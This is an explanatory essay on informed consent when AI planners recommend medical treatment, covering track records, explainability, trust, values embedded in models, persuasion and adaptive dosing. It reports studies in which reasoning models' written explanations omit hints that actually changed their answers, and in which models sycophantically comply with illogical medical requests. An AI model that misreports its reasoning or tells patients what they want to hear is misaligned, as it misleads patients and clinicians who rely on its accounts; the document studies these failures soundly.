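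Suppose two advisers each endorse a drug 80 percent of the time when it is right for the patient and 20 percent of the time when it is wrong, and the odds that it is right start out even. One endorsement multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the probability to 80 percent. If the second adviser's errors are independent of the first's, its endorsement multiplies the odds by 4 again, and the probability rises to about 94 percent. But if the second adviser always repeats the first one's view, its endorsement adds no information and the probability stays at 80 percent. Two apps that run on the same model may be close to this second case. Patients usually can't find out which model an app uses, let alone whether two models were trained on the same data.

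Credentials are easier to check. An AI planner's nearest equivalent to a credential is a regulator's clearance or a hospital's own evaluation, and a patient can ask the clinic whether either exists and what use it covers. Clearance to detect an irregular heartbeat is not evidence that a system can choose a drug for it. Exam scores are a poor substitute, as Bean and colleagues' experiment showed.

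A planner's developer has income and a reputation to protect, and its testers may too, though the planner itself has neither. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Patients can often learn who sells a planner and sometimes who paid for the tests, but rarely what the developer trained it to favor.

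Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of all. A novice can't predict a solar eclipse but can check whether one happens on the predicted day, and after enough correct predictions it becomes reasonable to believe the astronomer. Similarly, a patient can sometimes see that a treatment worked. This fails for anticoagulants, because a patient who doesn't have a stroke can't tell whether the drug prevented one. Only a comparison across many patients can show whether the planner's choices are good, and the patient can't make that comparison alone.

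In principle, it should be easier to establish a track record for a planner than for a doctor. A hospital can run the same version of a planner on ten thousand old cases, while few patients ever learn how their cardiologist's last hundred cases went. But the results apply only to the version tested. In practice, a patient can get arguments and extra opinions immediately, and credentials and some facts about interests by asking, but can get a track record only if someone has tested that version and published the results.

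### Whether tested accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London, whose position both Hatherley and Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, discuss, thinks that a good track record can make up for the lack of an explanation. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Medicine often doesn't know why its treatments work, and its explanations have often been wrong.
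2. Careful testing can show that a treatment works even when nobody can explain it.
3. So doctors may rely on a well-tested treatment that they can't explain.
4. An opaque AI system that has done well in careful tests is in the same position.
5. So doctors may rely on it too, and choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain will harm patients.

Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it steadies mood. Surgeons did have a clear explanation for radical mastectomy, that removing more tissue would leave less cancer to return, but trials eventually showed that less drastic surgery worked as well.

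The weakest step is the comparison between a planner and a drug. Lithium is the same substance for everyone who takes it, but a planner produces a new recommendation for each patient, and testers can check only some of them. A planner may also be accurate at one task and dangerous at another. A neural network trained on hospital records once rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. The records did show this, but only because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the ratings to decide whom to send home could have killed people. London would restrict each system to the specific decisions for which researchers have tested it. That seems right, but it narrows his conclusion, since predicting strokes and choosing drugs are different tasks.

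Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply to the charge that a preference for explainable systems is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer explainable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that this alone gives designers a reason to build explainable ones, since even an accurate system does little good if doctors ignore it.

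Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a more developed account of why accuracy can be enough for belief. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one whose results are trustworthy most of the time. They take over four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

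- Developers have checked the system against known solutions and against real data (verification and validation).
- Its results don't depend on arbitrary features of the model (robustness).
- It has a history of use, including failures.
- Experts in the field have judged it sound.

Durán and Jongsma count transparency as a further sign of reliability, but they doubt that it could replace the others. The usual way to make an opaque system transparent is to add a second program that displays what the first one is doing, for example as a heat map over a scan. But the user must also know that the display is accurate, and the second program may be just as opaque as the first.

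They also deny that a justified belief is enough to justify treatment. Suppose a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor might start antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are trying to keep the baby safe, and the prediction doesn't determine which of them is right. Similarly, a cardiologist may be fully justified in believing a planner's estimate that an anticoagulant would halve a patient's risk of stroke, but still not be justified in starting the drug until the patient agrees.

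### Whether patients need the planner's reasons

Bjerring and Busch accept that doctors should generally follow an AI system that is better than they are. They think this creates a conflict with the patient's role:

1. To make an informed decision of their own, patients need to share their doctor's understanding of how the symptoms relate to the diagnosis and treatment.
2. Doctors should follow AI systems that are more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than they are, unless something overrides this.
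3. Many of the best systems will be black boxes, so nobody will be able to explain their recommendations.
4. So doctors who follow the best systems will often be unable to give patients what they need to make the decision their own.

London argues that medicine is already full of opaque decisions. One answer is that a doctor who can't explain a recommendation can usually assume that some expert could. With a deep neural network, even the builders may have no explanation, and there is no guarantee that a causal one exists. Ordinary medicine sometimes lacks a causal explanation too, as with lithium, so AI would make an existing problem more common.

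In response to the general worry about autonomy, Durán and Jongsma argue that a planner can be opaque without depriving patients of choice. If it ranks several treatments and the doctor explains the risks and side effects of each, a patient can choose by their own values without knowing how the planner arrived at the ranking. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, similarly argues that rigorous validation can help provide the kind of explainability that autonomy requires. On these views, the patient needs to know the reasons for and against a treatment, but not necessarily how the planner produced the recommendation.

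This is mostly convincing, but patients lose the chance to correct a plan when they can't learn the reasons for it. Suppose the planner chooses a once-daily anticoagulant over a twice-daily one because the patient's record suggests that they miss doses. If the cardiologist knows this, she can mention it, and the patient can reply that their daughter now fills a pillbox every Sunday. If the choice is unexplained, the patient can accept or reject it but can't correct the assumption behind it. "A system that chooses better than my doctor chose this" is still a real reason, of the kind that Hardwig defends, and a person can make a decision their own by acting on it, but it doesn't give them any specific claim about their treatment to dispute.

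### Fluent explanations

A planner built on a language model will readily give reasons for its choices. If asked why it preferred a once-daily drug, it might write three clear paragraphs about kidney function and missed doses. Montanari Vergallo, Campanozzi and colleagues (2025), in *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?*, think that doctors should explain an AI system's rationale to patients, and that explainability lets a doctor judge the system's accuracy and use it as a second opinion. But doctors can rely on an explanation in these ways only if it is what researchers call faithful, meaning that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer.

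In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether the reasoning that two language models write out before answering includes what influenced the answer. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning included the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that included it.

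These were general academic questions, and both models are now out of date, so the percentages may not hold for current planners. *Faithful or Just Plausible*, the small study in which laypeople liked all the chatbots about equally, found a similar pattern with medical questions. The chatbots' written reasoning often had no effect on their answers, and the chatbots followed hints without acknowledging them.

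A medical record contains many possible hints. If an earlier note reads "Dr. Lee suggests apixaban", a planner might choose apixaban because of the note but cite the patient's kidney function as the reason. That explanation could be medically sound without showing whether the planner would have noticed if Dr. Lee was wrong.

Doctors can still use such explanations as lists of claims to check. If one of the claims is that the patient's kidney function is poor, and the cardiologist sees that the last blood test was normal, she has found a mistake.

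### Reliance and trust

Even a planner with a superb record may not be something that a patient can trust. Hatherley argues that patients can rely on AI systems but can't trust them:

1. Trusting someone involves more than predicting what they will do. It also involves believing that they have the right motives, such as goodwill, or holding them responsible for doing what they ought to do.
2. AI systems have no motives, and nobody can sensibly hold them responsible.
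3. So nobody can trust an AI system, though people can rely on one.

Hatherley's example of reliance without trust is a burglar who plans a break-in around a homeowner's habit of leaving at nine every Monday. The burglar relies on her to leave, but would have no right to feel betrayed if she stayed home. A man in pain who goes to his doctor of fifteen years does trust that doctor. Hatherley fears that patients will lose some of this trusting relationship as they come to rely on AI in place of doctors' judgment.

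Ferrario and co-authors object that Hatherley takes his definition of trust from relationships between people, which rules out trust in AI from the start. They propose "simple trust", in which a doctor relies on a system without continuing to check it. Hatherley replies that, under that definition, a burglar would start trusting a homeowner as soon as he stopped watching her house. Starke and co-authors note that people often speak of trusting bridges and institutions. Hatherley answers that people also say "jealous" when they mean "envious", though the two are different.

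Developers now train language models to act in their users' interests, so the claim that AI systems have no motives is less obviously true than when Hatherley first made it in 2020. His point about responsibility is harder to rebut. A patient can complain about a cardiologist, sue her or ask a board to take away her license, but cannot do any of this to an AI planner.

Under Faden and Beauchamp's account of consent, patients can validly consent to a plan they cannot check if their reliance on it is reasonable. But the account also holds that patients who authorize a plan take responsibility for it and give someone else the authority to carry it out, and an AI planner can't be held accountable for misusing that authority. Patients can therefore rely on the planner to be accurate, but they also need to trust someone who can be held accountable, whether the cardiologist who adopts the plan,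 the hospital that installed the system or the company that sells it.

### Reliable on average

*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Durán and Jongsma, mentions the common fear that black boxes make bias harder to detect. An accuracy figure can also hide bias, because a system that is right most of the time may still be wrong more often for some groups of patients than for others.

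Suppose a planner makes the right recommendation for 90 percent of all patients but only 70 percent of those with severe kidney disease, who make up 10 percent of the total. If x is its accuracy for everyone else, then:

0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × x = 0.90

The planner is right for about 92 percent of patients without severe kidney disease (0.83 ÷ 0.90). Among 1,000 patients, it makes 100 mistakes, 30 of them on the 100 patients with severe kidney disease and 70 on the other 900. A patient with the disease is therefore almost four times as likely as anyone else to get a wrong recommendation, which the overall accuracy of 90 percent does not show. In a clinic where half the patients had severe kidney disease, the same planner would be right only about 81 percent of the time.

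Telling a patient with kidney disease that the planner is "90 percent accurate" would mislead them, even though the figure is correct overall. The cardiologist should give the planner's accuracy for similar patients and compare it with that of cardiologists working alone. If cardiologists get 80 percent of such cases right, the patient has good reason to prefer the cardiologist. If they get only 60 percent right, because these cases are hard for everyone, the planner is still the better choice.

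She should also say how much evidence there is. If the 70 percent came from 100 patients with kidney disease, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 61 to 79 percent, and she might say, "This program does well for most people, but it gets about three in ten recommendations wrong for people with kidneys like yours. I'd rather we worked this one out ourselves." If it came from 20 patients, the range would be roughly 50 to 90 percent, and she would do better to say that nobody really knows how accurate the program is for people with kidney disease.

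Patients belong to many groups at once. Someone with kidney disease may also be 84 and have had a bleed, and there may be no test results for people with all three characteristics. A narrower group matches the patient more closely but contains fewer people. No formula determines how narrow the group should be, so the cardiologist has to judge which of the patient's characteristics are likely to matter and tell the patient if the tests included few people who shared them.

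### What the public needs to know

A cardiologist can give that advice only if someone has published the figures. Reliance on a planner should count as informed only if outsiders can find out which version researchers tested, for what decisions, on whom, and what counted as a right answer. If a planner matches the recommendations of a panel of cardiologists 90 percent of the time, that figure measures agreement with cardiologists and doesn't establish that the planner's patients have fewer strokes.

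The system's results should include how doctors did on the same cases, since a score of 90 percent is impressive only if doctors score lower. They should break down the errors by type and by patient group, give the number of people in each group, and show what went wrong after hospitals began using the system. Outsiders should also know who ran the tests, who paid for them and who is responsible for mistakes.

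Most patients will never read any of this, and on Hardwig's account they don't have to. But people without a stake in the product need to be able to read it and object, so that a patient who asks around has some chance of hearing about a problem. If only the developer has seen the results, every assurance the patient gets traces back to the company that profits from the product. Getting the same assurance from the clinic, the salesman and the leaflet then gives the patient almost no extra reason to trust the planner.

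A patient may still use a planner with no public record. People can validly consent to experimental drugs if they know that the drugs are experimental. The cardiologist would have to tell the patient that nobody outside the company knows how often the planner is right. The patient could then accept the plan anyway or ask what the cardiologist would recommend without the planner.

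## Whose values the plan contains and whether the choice is free

An AI planner with an excellent public record can still recommend the wrong treatment for a particular patient. The record measures how well the planner predicts strokes and bleeds, but to recommend a drug, the planner must also weigh one against the other. The right weights depend on how much each outcome matters to the patient, and testing cannot establish that without asking the patient.

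### Predictions and weights

Imagine 1,000 people with atrial fibrillation who bleed more easily than most. Without an anticoagulant, 40 of them would have a stroke in the next year and 10 would have a major bleed. If they all took the drug, 14 would have a stroke and 30 would have a major bleed. The drug would therefore prevent 26 strokes and cause 20 major bleeds. (These figures are illustrative.)

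Let w be how bad a stroke is compared with a major bleed, so that w = 2 means a stroke is twice as bad. If harm is counted in bleeds, the drug spares the group 26w and costs it 20, so treatment is better only if:

26w > 20, which means w > 20 ÷ 26 ≈ 0.77

Two patients can accept all of the planner's predictions and should still choose differently if they weigh the harms differently. One who thinks a stroke is half as bad as a major bleed should refuse the drug, while one who thinks they are equally bad should take it.

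Doctors can ask patients for something very close to w. At a Polish clinic described in *Low bleeding acceptance is associated with increased death risk*, a physician explained strokes and major bleeds to 173 patients on anticoagulants. Each patient then chose a number from 0 to 12 on a card to show how many major bleeds, at most, they would accept to prevent one major stroke. On the figures above, the drug suits anyone who answers 1 or more.

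Doctors can't assume that patients share their own weights. Okumura, Inoue and colleagues (2015), in *Japanese Patients’ and Physicians’ Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation*, had 152 patients and 164 physicians choose between hypothetical treatments, and inferred from the choices how much each outcome mattered. Patients treated a disabling stroke as 2.6 times as important as a major bleed outside the skull, while physicians treated the two as equal. (Some of the researchers worked for Janssen and Bayer, which sell an anticoagulant.)

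Both groups' weights favor the drug in the example. But suppose the risk of stroke were lower, so that the drug prevented only 10 strokes and still caused 20 bleeds. Treatment would then be better only if w were above 2. A planner with the physicians' weights would advise against the drug, and one with the patients' weights would recommend it.

A fixed threshold hides this choice. Suppose the planner recommends the drug to everyone whose yearly risk of stroke is above 2 percent. The drug in the example prevents 65 percent of strokes, so among 1,000 people at the threshold it would prevent 13 strokes and cause 20 bleeds. The threshold therefore corresponds to a w of about 1.5 (20 ÷ 13), but the cardiologist sees only "anticoagulant recommended". The drug is worth taking at any risk above about 1 percent for a patient whose w is 3, but only above about 6 percent for one whose w is 0.5. If both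 have a risk of 4 percent, the planner recommends the drug to both, although only the first should take it.

Medical guidelines also use fixed thresholds, but a committee publishes each guideline with the reasons for it, and a cardiologist who knows the threshold can depart from it.

### Fixed values and flexible ones

IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that ranked cancer treatments for doctors, contained a weighting of this kind. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, used it to argue that AI could bring back paternalism:

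1. The best treatment for a patient depends partly on what the patient values. One person with advanced cancer wants every extra month, and another wants fewer side effects.
2. Watson ranked treatments by a single aim, longer survival, whatever the particular patient wanted.
3. Nothing prompted doctors or patients to notice this, so they could mistake the ranking for the medically correct answer.
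4. When a system's fixed values determine the ranking in this way, they take the place of the patient's values.
5. So AI systems that recommend treatment should be "value-flexible", meaning that each patient's own values drive the ranking.

McDougall thinks it is too late for the doctor and patient to discuss values once they have the list, because the patient is then reacting to a ranking based on other priorities. Watson also marked some treatments in red as "not recommended", and a busy doctor might never mention those.

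The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objected that McDougall had confused AI with machine learning, overlooked how large datasets could personalize medicine, and failed to distinguish giving advice from making a decision. In her response, *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019), McDougall denied predicting a catastrophe and said that such systems bring both risks and opportunities for shared decisions.

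Di Nucci's point about advice is fair, since Watson treated nobody and patients could still refuse. But a patient who doesn't know that the advice depends on how outcomes were weighted has no reason to question the weighting. The point about data is weaker, because more data might show that a patient's risk of stroke is 3 percent rather than 4, but medical data seldom record how much the patient dreads a bleed.

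Giving the system the same goal as the patient doesn't fully solve the problem either. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes Alice, who has cancer and prefers a longer life to comfort, but only because she hopes to see her granddaughter born. If chemotherapy wouldn't keep her alive that long, she loses her reason to endure it. Even if her doctor knows that a system is designed to prolong life as much as possible, the doctor may not know whether its recommendation suits her.

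The philosopher Jonathan Birch and three co-authors made a related argument about breast cancer screening. Software can estimate the probability that a mammogram shows cancer, but someone has to decide how high the probability must be before the clinic calls the patient back for a biopsy. A low threshold means more false alarms, and a high one means more missed cancers. Let p be the probability of cancer and k be how many times worse a missed cancer is than a needless recall. If a recall always finds a cancer that is there, then it is better to recall the patient when:

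p × k > 1 − p, which means p > 1 ÷ (1 + k)

A patient who thinks a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm should want to be recalled once the chance of cancer reaches 5 percent, and one who thinks it is 4 times as bad should want a recall at 20 percent. Birch and co-authors mention a 70 percent threshold, only as an illustration. That threshold would imply that a missed cancer is less than half as bad as a false alarm, which hardly any patient would accept if someone explained it to them that way.

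They would have developers show the clinician the probability itself, or ask patients beforehand about the trade-off between errors and tailor the recommendation to the answers. The questions would work like the questionnaire that investment firms use to find out how much risk a client will tolerate. They admit that the wording could influence the answers and that many patients have never heard of overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). Some patients will also have no preference, so the software still needs a default. That default is also a fixed weighting, but patients can change it if they can see it.

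### The values in language models

Language models seem well suited to building flexible planners, because patients can describe what matters to them in their own words. The proof-of-concept paper *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* had GPT-4 imitate several models of doctor-patient communication. But a planner that adapts its conversation to the patient may not adapt its recommendation.

Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested how much a patient's stated values change the treatment recommended by GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model advised on one oncology case and one cardiology case, and rated how aggressive its own recommendation was from 1 to 5. In the control version, the patient stated no preferences. In 12 other versions, the patient expressed a value, such as caring more about quality of life than length of life. The models acknowledged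 the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. When the patient's statement implied more or less aggressive treatment, DeepSeek-R1's rating always moved in that direction, and Gemini 3 Pro's did so 62.5 percent of the time.

Basu also had GPT-5.2 list the patient's values before making a recommendation, but this did not make its advice more responsive. Having it score each treatment against several criteria seemed to help a little, but the difference could have been due to chance.

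This is a pilot study, with two cases and ratings that the models gave themselves. We also can't tell from it how far the advice should have changed, since some treatments are right for nearly everyone with chest pain, whatever their values. But it gives doctors a good reason not to treat a planner's statement "I've taken your preferences into account" as evidence that it has.

If a model's advice changes only a little, the values it starts with matter a great deal. Nobody sets these values by hand, so researchers have to infer them from the model's choices. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues wrote 50 cases with a language model's help and had physicians review them. Each case offers two medically reasonable options that favor different values. In one case, a doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily, which protects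 the patient from harm, or respect the patient's wish to leave. The researchers gave every case to 12 models ten times each and to 25 American physicians once.

The researchers used the choices to estimate the relative weight each model or physician gave to autonomy, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm and justice. The physicians as a group gave autonomy 43.7 percent of the weight. Eight models fell within the range of the individual physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy only 6.1 to 12.8 percent.

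The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on which values the researchers thought each option served. When other physicians relabeled the options, only two of the 12 models kept the same ranking of all four values. The comparison between the models and the physicians changed less, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the physicians.

The models' consistency may matter more to patients than their average values. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 percent of the physicians chose the same option, so a patient who asked several of them could easily have heard both recommendations. A typical model's explanation usually mentioned the values on both sides, but in 82 percent of cases the model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten when asked repeatedly. One popular AI planner could therefore give millions of people the same answer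 to a question on which doctors disagree.

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how 11 models chose between two options in 208 cases about rare diseases. When one option favored justice, meaning the fair use of scarce resources, the models chose it 57 to 70 percent of the time. They mostly favored equal shares over giving more to the sickest. That could be bad for people with rare diseases, whose treatment often costs far more than an equal share.

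The choices also varied with who was deciding. In the GPT models, the odds of choosing the option that favored autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual made the decision as when a committee did. However, the researchers did not change only the decision-maker within the same case, so the cases may have differed in other ways. Almost all the justice cases involved committees, and GPT-4.1 wrote the first drafts of all of them. The study is better evidence that models lean toward equal shares than that they defer to whoever is in charge.

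One proposed remedy is a label, like those on food, that discloses an AI tool's values. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes the proposal, which appeared in the journal *NEJM AI*. According to *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, the label would record how a tool behaves on a set of test cases. It could show, for example, that the tool's choices match those of most insurers but not most patients. This would help a hospital choose a planner more than it would help a patient whose values differ from the majority's.

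Decisions like the one about the anticoagulant have a simpler remedy. The planner can report that the drug prevents 26 strokes and causes 20 bleeds, ask the patient what the Polish doctors asked, and work out which option fits the answer. It then doesn't need the right values of its own. This is harder for cancer treatment, where there are more outcomes and patients may not know what they want until they have talked it over.

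### Influence and control

A planner that asks patients for their values can still influence what they say. Influence doesn't always make consent less voluntary, though. The cardiologist in the example could try to affect the patient's decision in several ways:

- **Informing:** she gives the numbers of strokes and bleeds and lets the patient weigh them.
- **Persuading:** she offers reasons that the patient can assess. "You told me you dread a stroke more than anything, so I think you should take it."
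- **Manipulating:** she gets the patient to agree by some means other than good reasons, such as describing a stroke in frightening detail and hurrying past the bleeds.
- **Coercing:** she threatens to make the patient worse off. "If you won't take it, I'll stop treating your other conditions."

Informing and persuading leave the patient in control. Coercion doesn't, and manipulation often doesn't, depending on how hard it is to resist.

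The line between informing and manipulating is hard to draw, because a planner can steer people with accurate figures. It could say that the drug "cuts your risk of stroke by 65 percent" and "adds 2 percentage points to your risk of a major bleed", or that the drug "triples your risk of a major bleed" and "lowers your risk of stroke by 2.6 percentage points". Both descriptions fit the example, but the second would probably frighten off more patients.

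In a 1982 experiment, Barbara McNeil and co-authors asked patients, graduate students and radiologists to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some people read that 90 of 100 patients survive surgery, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years, while all 100 survive radiation, 77 are alive after a year and 22 after five years. Others read the same outcomes stated as numbers of deaths. Radiation was chosen by 18 percent of those who read about survival and 44 percent of those who read about deaths. The wording affected the radiologists as much as the patients.

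Every explanation has to describe risks in some way, so framing can't always count as manipulation. A reasonable test is whether the patient would make the same choice if the same figures were framed the other way. If not, the choice depends more on the wording than on the patient's values. An AI planner can easily present both versions every time, which most doctors don't do. But a developer who tested thousands of wordings and kept the one that got the most patients to accept a drug would be manipulating them, even if every sentence were true.

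### Persuasion and flattery by chatbots

Experiments have found that chatbots can influence health decisions, though not always more than a leaflet. In 2025, Neil Sehgal and co-authors reported a randomized trial with 930 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom who were hesitant about the HPV vaccine, which protects against cervical and other cancers. Compared with no message, a chatbot conversation of about three minutes raised parents' stated intention to vaccinate by 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. Official public health material raised it at least as much, and its effect lasted better over the next 15 days.

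This is mildly reassuring, but a planner that talks to a patient every week and has read their medical record has far more opportunity to persuade them than a three-minute chat allows. A patient persuaded by good reasons can still choose freely. The worry is a planner whose owner profits when patients say yes, because patients can't easily tell whether it is giving them the best reasons or the most persuasive ones.

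Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is almost the opposite problem. Shan Chen, Danielle Bitterman and co-authors tested it in 2025 with requests that made no medical sense. In one, they told models that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note advising people to take acetaminophen instead. Tylenol is acetaminophen, and the models could match brand names to generic ones, but the GPT models complied every time. They refused far more often when the researchers explicitly told them they could refuse and asked them to recall the facts first. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

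Suppose the patient with atrial fibrillation types, "Blood thinners are basically rat poison, so I'm better off without them, right?" (Warfarin, an older blood thinner, was originally used as rat poison.) A sycophantic planner might agree, and the patient would then believe that an independent adviser had confirmed their mistaken view. Nobody has imposed their will on the patient, so the choice is voluntary in one sense, and the damage is mainly to the patient's understanding.

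A planner should adapt to the patient's values but not to their beliefs about the drug. It should weigh bleeds more heavily for a roofer who says that a bleed would end their career, but it should correct a patient who says that the drug never prevents strokes. Developers who train a model to please its users may find it hard to make it adapt to patients' values without also adapting to their beliefs.

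### When AI is the only care available

Some patients can accept an AI system's help or go without. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) discusses three examples from sub-Saharan Africa. In Tanzania, software reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis in places with no radiologist. In Zambia, AI systems screen for tuberculosis and for eye damage from diabetes. In Ghana, mobile phone companies and other firms run chatbots that ask about symptoms and recommend what to do. Some people may rely mainly on the chatbot to decide whether to see a health worker.

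A lack of alternatives doesn't by itself make consent invalid. Someone with appendicitis in a town with one surgeon can validly consent to surgery. The surgeon didn't cause the appendicitis and isn't threatening to make it worse. Similarly, a health service that brings X-ray software to a district without a radiologist gives people an option they didn't have before. Someone who accepts because they would otherwise get no screening is under pressure, but the pressure comes from poverty and a shortage of doctors, not from the offer.

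The same goes for price. If a patient in a rich country can afford an AI service but not a cardiologist, their choice of the AI service can be valid even if it is unjust that they have to make it.

There are two exceptions. If a hospital dismissed its cardiologists to push patients toward its planner, it would be removing an option patients already had, which is much closer to coercion. A company that runs the only service might demand something unrelated in return, such as permission to sell patients' health data. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, treat exploitation and domination as separate wrongs from coercion. A patient who gives up their data to get a diagnosis may be consenting to the diagnosis, but the company is still exploiting them.

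In Brown and Yamoah's cases, the more basic problem is that patients may not know there is anything to consent to. They write that people in the Tanzanian programs are not told that software has analyzed their X-rays, and have no formal way to ask a person to check the result. In one early Tanzanian study, the software gave a person with tuberculosis a higher score than a person without it about 84 percent of the time. That is useful where nobody else can read the X-ray, but the software can still make many mistakes. Brown and Yamoah collected no data from patients, so their paper doesn't show how many knew about the software or would have objected to it.

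They propose that patients should be told about the system in their own language and get an explanation they can use, and that every system should let a patient or clinician request human review before anyone acts on its output. Telling people takes few resources, but human review takes many more in a district that uses software because it has no radiologists, and requiring it everywhere could end the screening. A clinic with little staff time could start by reviewing the results of people who have symptoms but whom the software has cleared. People with a positive result will normally have further tests, while someone whose tuberculosis the software missed may go home and infect their family.

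### Patients who cannot state their values

Some patients can't give a weighting. If the patient with atrial fibrillation has advanced dementia and left no instructions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. They did no better if the patient had picked them for the role or had discussed treatment with them.

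Annette Rid and Wendler later proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey many people about the treatments they would want if they lost the ability to decide, and record characteristics such as age, sex and religion. A statistical model would then use these characteristics to estimate what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. In 2024, Brian Earp and co-authors proposed a personalized version, a language model trained further on the patient's own emails, social media posts, medical records and earlier treatment decisions. They argued that it was technically feasible, but did not build and test one.

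A common objection to the original predictor is that it treats patients as members of groups. A doctor who knows that 70 percent of religious women in their eighties would refuse a treatment still knows little about whether a particular one would, or why. The personalized version partly answers this objection because it draws on the patient's own writing. But people's emails may not reveal what they would want in a hospital. Someone who joked for years about preferring death to a nursing home may not have meant it, or may have changed their mind.

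Accuracy is also hard to check. Researchers can compare a predictor's answers with those of people who can still speak for themselves, as the studies of surrogates did, but they can't ask someone with advanced dementia whether the prediction still holds. If the patient wrote little that is relevant, a language model will fill the gap with the values it already has. A predictor built on a model that gives autonomy little weight could then attribute the same priorities to the patient, and relatives would probably find that harder to notice than an ordinary mistake.

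Other critics fear that a predictor would push families aside. Many people want a spouse or child to decide for them, even if that relative might guess wrong, because they trust the relative or want to spare them a conflict with a machine. Supporters reply that the surrogate could use the prediction as advice. A daughter who has to decide alone might be glad to know what her mother's words suggest she would want, and might also notice that the program has misread one of her mother's jokes.

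Even a perfect prediction that a patient would have given permission is not consent, because she has not given it. She could come closer to consenting by authorizing a predictor while she is still competent, and choosing which of her records it may use and whether her daughter can overrule it. Without that authorization, the prediction is evidence of what she would have wanted, and someone else must still make the decision and take responsibility for it.

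## Consent to treatment that an AI delivers and adjusts over time

A patient who agrees to take the same anticoagulant tablet twice a day knows what they have agreed to. But the right dose of warfarin, an older anticoagulant, varies from person to person and changes with diet, illness and other drugs. Patients have regular blood tests to measure how slowly their blood clots (the INR), and someone adjusts the dose to keep the INR within a target range, usually 2 to 3. If software makes the adjustments, the patient consents once and the software may then choose doses for years.

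### Acts, procedures and rules

A patient can consent to a single act, such as taking 5 mg of warfarin tonight, or to a procedure with known steps, such as gallbladder removal. They can also consent to a decision rule, which determines later treatment from new information. With a rule for adjusting warfarin, for example, nobody knows the later doses when the patient consents, because they depend on blood tests that haven't been done yet.

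Some dosing rules are simple enough to print on a card, such as "if the INR is below 2, raise the weekly dose by 10 percent". A patient could use that rule to work out their own dose. If a neural network chooses the dose, the patient can't predict it even if they know their test result. They can still understand what the network is meant to achieve and how far it may change the dose.

A single conversation at the start doesn't suit either kind of rule well. The patient might later start taking ibuprofen or go back to work on roofs, while the software keeps dosing under consent given in different circumstances. Regular appointments would have given the patient a chance to reconsider.

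Small risks also add up. An insulin pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, or 105,120 a year. Suppose each decision has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerously wrong, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one dangerous error in a year is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^105,120 ≈ 0.65

The clinician should give the risk from the AI's decisions over a month or a year, because a patient who heard only the risk per decision would think it negligible.

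Patients already authorize some decisions before anyone makes them. Someone having keyhole surgery for gallstones usually agrees that the surgeon may switch to an open operation if scar tissue gets in the way. Faden and Beauchamp's account allows this. But permission to respond to what the surgeon finds doesn't cancel a refusal. Mary Schloendorff's surgeons had no right to remove the tumor they found, because she had forbidden an operation.

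The comparison with a surgeon supports continuing consent only up to a point. Consent to surgery ends with the operation, while consent to treatment by a pump may last for years. A surgeon who finds something nobody had discussed can recognize that it falls outside the agreement, close the wound and ask the patient later. Software will stop for an unforeseen problem only if the problem happens to trigger one of its limits. Patients can hold a surgeon responsible but not software, and someone can replace the software with a new version overnight.

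### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm predicts how it will change, and a pump increases, reduces or stops the insulin. Later readings show the effect of earlier doses, and the algorithm adjusts the insulin again. With most systems, users still have to enter what they are about to eat.

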